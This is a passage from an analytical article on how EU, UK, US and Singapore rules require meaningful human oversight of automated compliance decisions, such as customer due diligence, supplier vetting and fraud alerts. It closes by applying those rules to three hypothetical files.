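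The duty may conflict with banks' plans to save money. McKinsey expects experts to review only 10 to 20% of new customers. A European bank that worked this way would have to explain how the other decisions received meaningful human intervention. It could argue that staff intervened by setting the rules and checking a sample, which Baum and Laux would count as a form of human control. That argument is risky because the article applies to "any decision" of the kinds it lists.

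The staff time needed depends on what "meaningful" requires, which the article doesn't define. Suppose a bank takes on 100,000 customers a year. Spending five minutes on each would take about 8,300 hours, or the work of five full-time employees. Spending an hour on each would take about 60 employees. The article does give the intervention's purpose, which is to ensure that the decision is accurate and appropriate. An employee who approves a file after ten seconds, without opening any evidence, can hardly have ensured either.

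The list of decisions does not include closing an alert or blocking a single payment from an existing account. The regulation does require businesses to record how they assessed a suspicion, whether or not they reported it, and to keep the record for five years after the relationship ends. The American regulator demanded something similar of Bank of America. These records let an inspector find a bad decision later, but they don't ensure that a person reviews an alert before the software closes it. The regulation also says that businesses in an information-sharing partnership may exchange AI-generated information about customers only if the process that produced it had adequate human oversight.

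### Being able to step in

UK law used to contain the same Article 22 as EU law. Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced it, and the change took full effect on 5 February 2026. A company in the UK may now let software alone take most significant decisions about individuals. It must give them information about the decision, let them respond to and contest it, and provide human intervention if they ask.

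Stricter rules still apply to sensitive data, such as data about health or religion. They also apply when a company's legal basis for using personal data is a "recognised legitimate interest", meaning a purpose on a statutory list that includes preventing crime. A company that screens people for fraud on that basis can't leave a significant decision entirely to software, though it may be able to if it has a different legal basis for the same screening.

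A decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision depends on profiling, which means using software to evaluate someone's personal characteristics. The Act doesn't define "meaningful", but it lets ministers do so for particular cases.

The same section sets a much weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives no human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them. A reviewer who clicks "approve" 200 times in a morning had the opportunity to reject each decision, so none of them would count as entirely automated. Parliament chose to require "meaningful involvement" for companies instead of using this wording, which suggests that the opportunity to disagree is not enough for them.

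The British safeguards depend on people using them. Suppose a company's software refuses 1,000 self-employed suppliers, 50 of them ask for a person to look again, and the person reverses 20 of the refusals. If 4% of the other 950 refusals were also wrong, 38 mistakes would go unreviewed. Wrong approvals would also go unreviewed, because a supplier who should have been refused has no reason to object.

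The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk while they are in use, whether or not anyone complains. Under Article 14, developers must design such a system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Under Article 26, a company that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

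These duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation postponed them. The law firm Cooley says the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026. The National Law Review gives the new start date as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems. The leasing industry body Leaseurope gives it as 2 August 2028 for AI built into products, such as the pumps themselves.

Many tools in this field will probably never come under Article 14. A stand-alone system is high-risk only if its purpose is on a list in the Act, which includes recruitment, education, law enforcement and assessing individuals' credit. The list does not include vetting companies or comparing internal policies with new laws, and its entry on credit excludes tools for detecting financial fraud. Vanguard-MAS and ComplianceNLP, if used as their developers describe, therefore seem to fall outside the article, as does most software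 that monitors payments for banks.

The same tool can become high-risk if a company uses it for a different purpose. The list covers systems for recruiting or selecting people, under a heading that includes access to self-employment. If the pump maker adapts its supplier tool to choose among freelance engineers, it may be using a high-risk system without buying new software. A company that classifies its tools only by their product descriptions would miss this.

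### Answering for the result

The EU's supply-chain directive, the CSDDD, requires very large companies to find and address harm to people and the environment in their own operations and their supply chains. In early 2026, the EU limited it to companies with more than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in turnover, and postponed it to July 2029. A company must first use reasonably available information to identify where harm is most likely and most severe, then investigate those areas in depth. It must also consult the people affected, such as workers. But the directive doesn't require a person to approve each supplier, so a company could fully automate its choice of suppliers and still comply if its measures against harm were appropriate.

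Recital 68 of the 2024 text encourages companies to use digital tools, such as satellites and online platforms, to gather information at lower cost. It says companies should also address the risks of these tools and have a way to verify the information they produce. A recital explains a law but doesn't create a duty, so recital 68 doesn't oblige companies to verify a tool's output. A company that never did so might still breach the directive if it missed serious harm as a result.

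One of the amendments may make this more likely. It limits a large company's ability to ask smaller business partners for information it can reasonably get elsewhere. This protects small suppliers from excessive questionnaires, but it also makes tools that search public sources more attractive, and those tools find very little information about what happens inside a factory. Someone who knows what the public sources leave out should therefore judge whether the information is reasonably available elsewhere.

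In the United States, the Justice Department's guidance on compliance programmes has included questions about AI since September 2024. Prosecutors ask whether a company has controls to check that its AI is reliable and that staff use it only for its intended purpose. They also ask how the company holds people accountable for AI use. These questions do not create legal duties, but if prosecutors investigate a company, its answers can affect whether they bring charges and how large the penalty is.

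The most demanding question is what "baseline of human decision-making" the company uses to assess its AI. To answer, the pump maker must know how well its reviewers decided without the tool. If it introduced the tool for every file at once and measured nothing beforehand, it has no baseline. It can still create one by having reviewers decide a set of old files without it, but this gets harder every year as their skills fade.

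The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, published its final guidelines on AI risk on 7 October 2026. They apply to every financial institution, including OCBC, the bank that uses AI to find money mules. According to The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools*, a bank remains accountable for the AI in its services even if another company built it. Each institution must keep an inventory of its AI uses that includes the people accountable for them. Its risk assessments must consider how much autonomy each system has.

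The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector* lists human oversight among the controls that institutions should apply and regularly review. If an institution can't bring the risks of a third-party tool within its limits, it should consider restricting, suspending or replacing the tool. That is difficult if its staff can no longer do the work by hand. According to Digital Policy Alert, the guidelines on management oversight and risk systems take effect from 7 October 2027, and those on controls for each AI system and the skills to run it from 7 October 2028.

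MAS asks for much less when a use is low-risk. The Straits Times lists drafting e-mails and summarising internal meeting notes as uses for which a basic policy is enough. Summarising why a customer looks like a criminal is technically similar, but a mistake could lead the bank to close the customer's account, so the bank should not treat it as low-risk.

The clearest published account of who should oversee AI is Hogan Lovells' *From principles to practice*, which covers the November 2025 draft. It explains that the draft called for overseers to have the necessary capabilities and authority, and for systems to be designed to make oversight easier. The firm describes the recommendations as non-binding but expects MAS to examine them during routine inspections, so a bank would be unwise to treat them as optional. MAS also plans to consult in 2027 on whether agents need further guidance.

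International guidance is moving in the same direction. *From Principles To Practice* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reports that in October 2026 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, published 12 non-binding practices for adopting AI. The firm sees regulators relying more on evidence that controls work in practice.

### Does requiring oversight work?

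Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that these policies can do harm. He examined 41 of them and concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the required oversight, so the policies create a false sense of security. A government can defend a flawed tool by pointing to the official who checks its output, and when something goes wrong, the official takes the blame instead of the people who chose the tool.

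Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public would review the justification before the agency could go ahead. The requirement for evidence would suit companies just as well. Public review is harder to apply to companies, since the pump maker has trade secrets and doesn't answer to voters, but a regulator or an outside auditor could do some of the reviewing.

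Green's premise is too pessimistic for some compliance work, such as checking court filings, which law students did more accurately with an AI assistant. But his argument fully applies to a reviewer who has 30 seconds and no access to the documents. Under many of the legal texts, a company could call that reviewer its human oversight until somebody challenged it.

*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines what the law can reasonably demand of human overseers. Article 14 of the Act requires developers to enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias. A regulator would struggle to prove that someone was not aware of it, and people who know about the bias can still fall for it. The duty also falls mainly on the developer, who can put a warning on the screen but can't control how many files the customer gives each reviewer. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the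 Act's technical standards should refer to current research on how people work with AI, and question whether the law should regulate the risk of bias directly instead of only requiring awareness.

There is still a good case for keeping the duty. The Dutch authority could fine Uber for automated suspensions because the law requires human involvement in such decisions. Without that requirement, the authority would have had to find some other fault in the system, which is much harder for an outsider. A person can also consider facts that the software has no field for, such as the payslips that Robodebt's averaging left out. If lawmakers abolished the duty without separately adopting Green's demand for evidence, companies would have one fewer obligation and nothing in its place.

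The disagreement is mostly about what counts as fulfilling the duty. If a signature is enough, Green is right, and the signature may be worse than nothing because it reassures people who would otherwise ask questions. If the company has to show that its reviewers change bad decisions, the duty becomes a version of what Green proposes. The word "meaningful" in the newer laws leaves room for this second reading. From July 2027, a supervisor could ask a bank what share of deliberately planted errors its reviewers caught last year, and treat a very low figure as evidence that the intervention did not ensure accuracy. The binding laws discussed here don't explicitly require companies to collect that figure, and it would be sensible to add that requirement.

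### Three files

Suppose the pump maker and the bank are both in the EU, and it is autumn 2027. The pump maker is deciding about Northmoor and about a self-employed engineer who repairs its pumps. The bank is deciding about the customer who received €9,000 from 14 strangers and sent nearly all of it abroad.

| | Northmoor | Self-employed engineer | Bank customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must a person take part in the decision? | No | Yes, if it affects the engineer significantly and no exception applies | Yes, to refuse or keep the customer or change the level of checks |
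| Can the subject demand a human review? | No | Yes, if the company relies on the contract or consent exception | The customer can get an explanation and challenge the decision, except over a report of suspicion |
| Will Article 14 of the AI Act apply? | Probably not | Possibly, from December 2027 | Probably not |
| Who answers for the result? | The pump maker | The pump maker, and perhaps the vendor of a score | The bank |

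Under these laws, software could approve or refuse Northmoor without anyone reading the file. A mistake in that file could cost €4 million and put faulty boards into hospital pumps, while a mistake about the engineer might cost the company a few thousand euros. Data protection law protects the person a decision is about and leaves the patients who depend on that decision to product-safety law. If the pump maker's reviewers read only the files that data protection law requires a person to decide, they would spend their time on engineers and would not review Northmoor.

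The engineer's rights depend on the effect of the refusal. If the pump maker provides 80% of the engineer's income, losing the contract is much like an Uber driver losing access to the app. If it provides 2%, the refusal may not be significant enough for Article 22 to apply. An engineer who does the same work through a limited company is legally a company supplier, like Northmoor, and may lose the protection even though a refusal would hurt just as much. A cautious company would treat the engineer the same either way. In the UK, software could refuse the engineer outright, provided the company explained the decision and made a person available on request.

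The bank's software may raise the alert on its own, but Article 76(5) requires a person to intervene before the bank monitors the customer more closely or closes the account. To do that properly, the analyst has to consider both the reasons behind the score and the innocent explanation, that the customer was collecting money for a group holiday. If the software instead closes the alert, the article may not require anyone to review it, unless supervisors treat each closed alert as a decision to keep the customer. Without such a requirement, the bank could legally let a money mule carry on without anyone having checked the alert, even though it would need human review to close an innocent customer's account.
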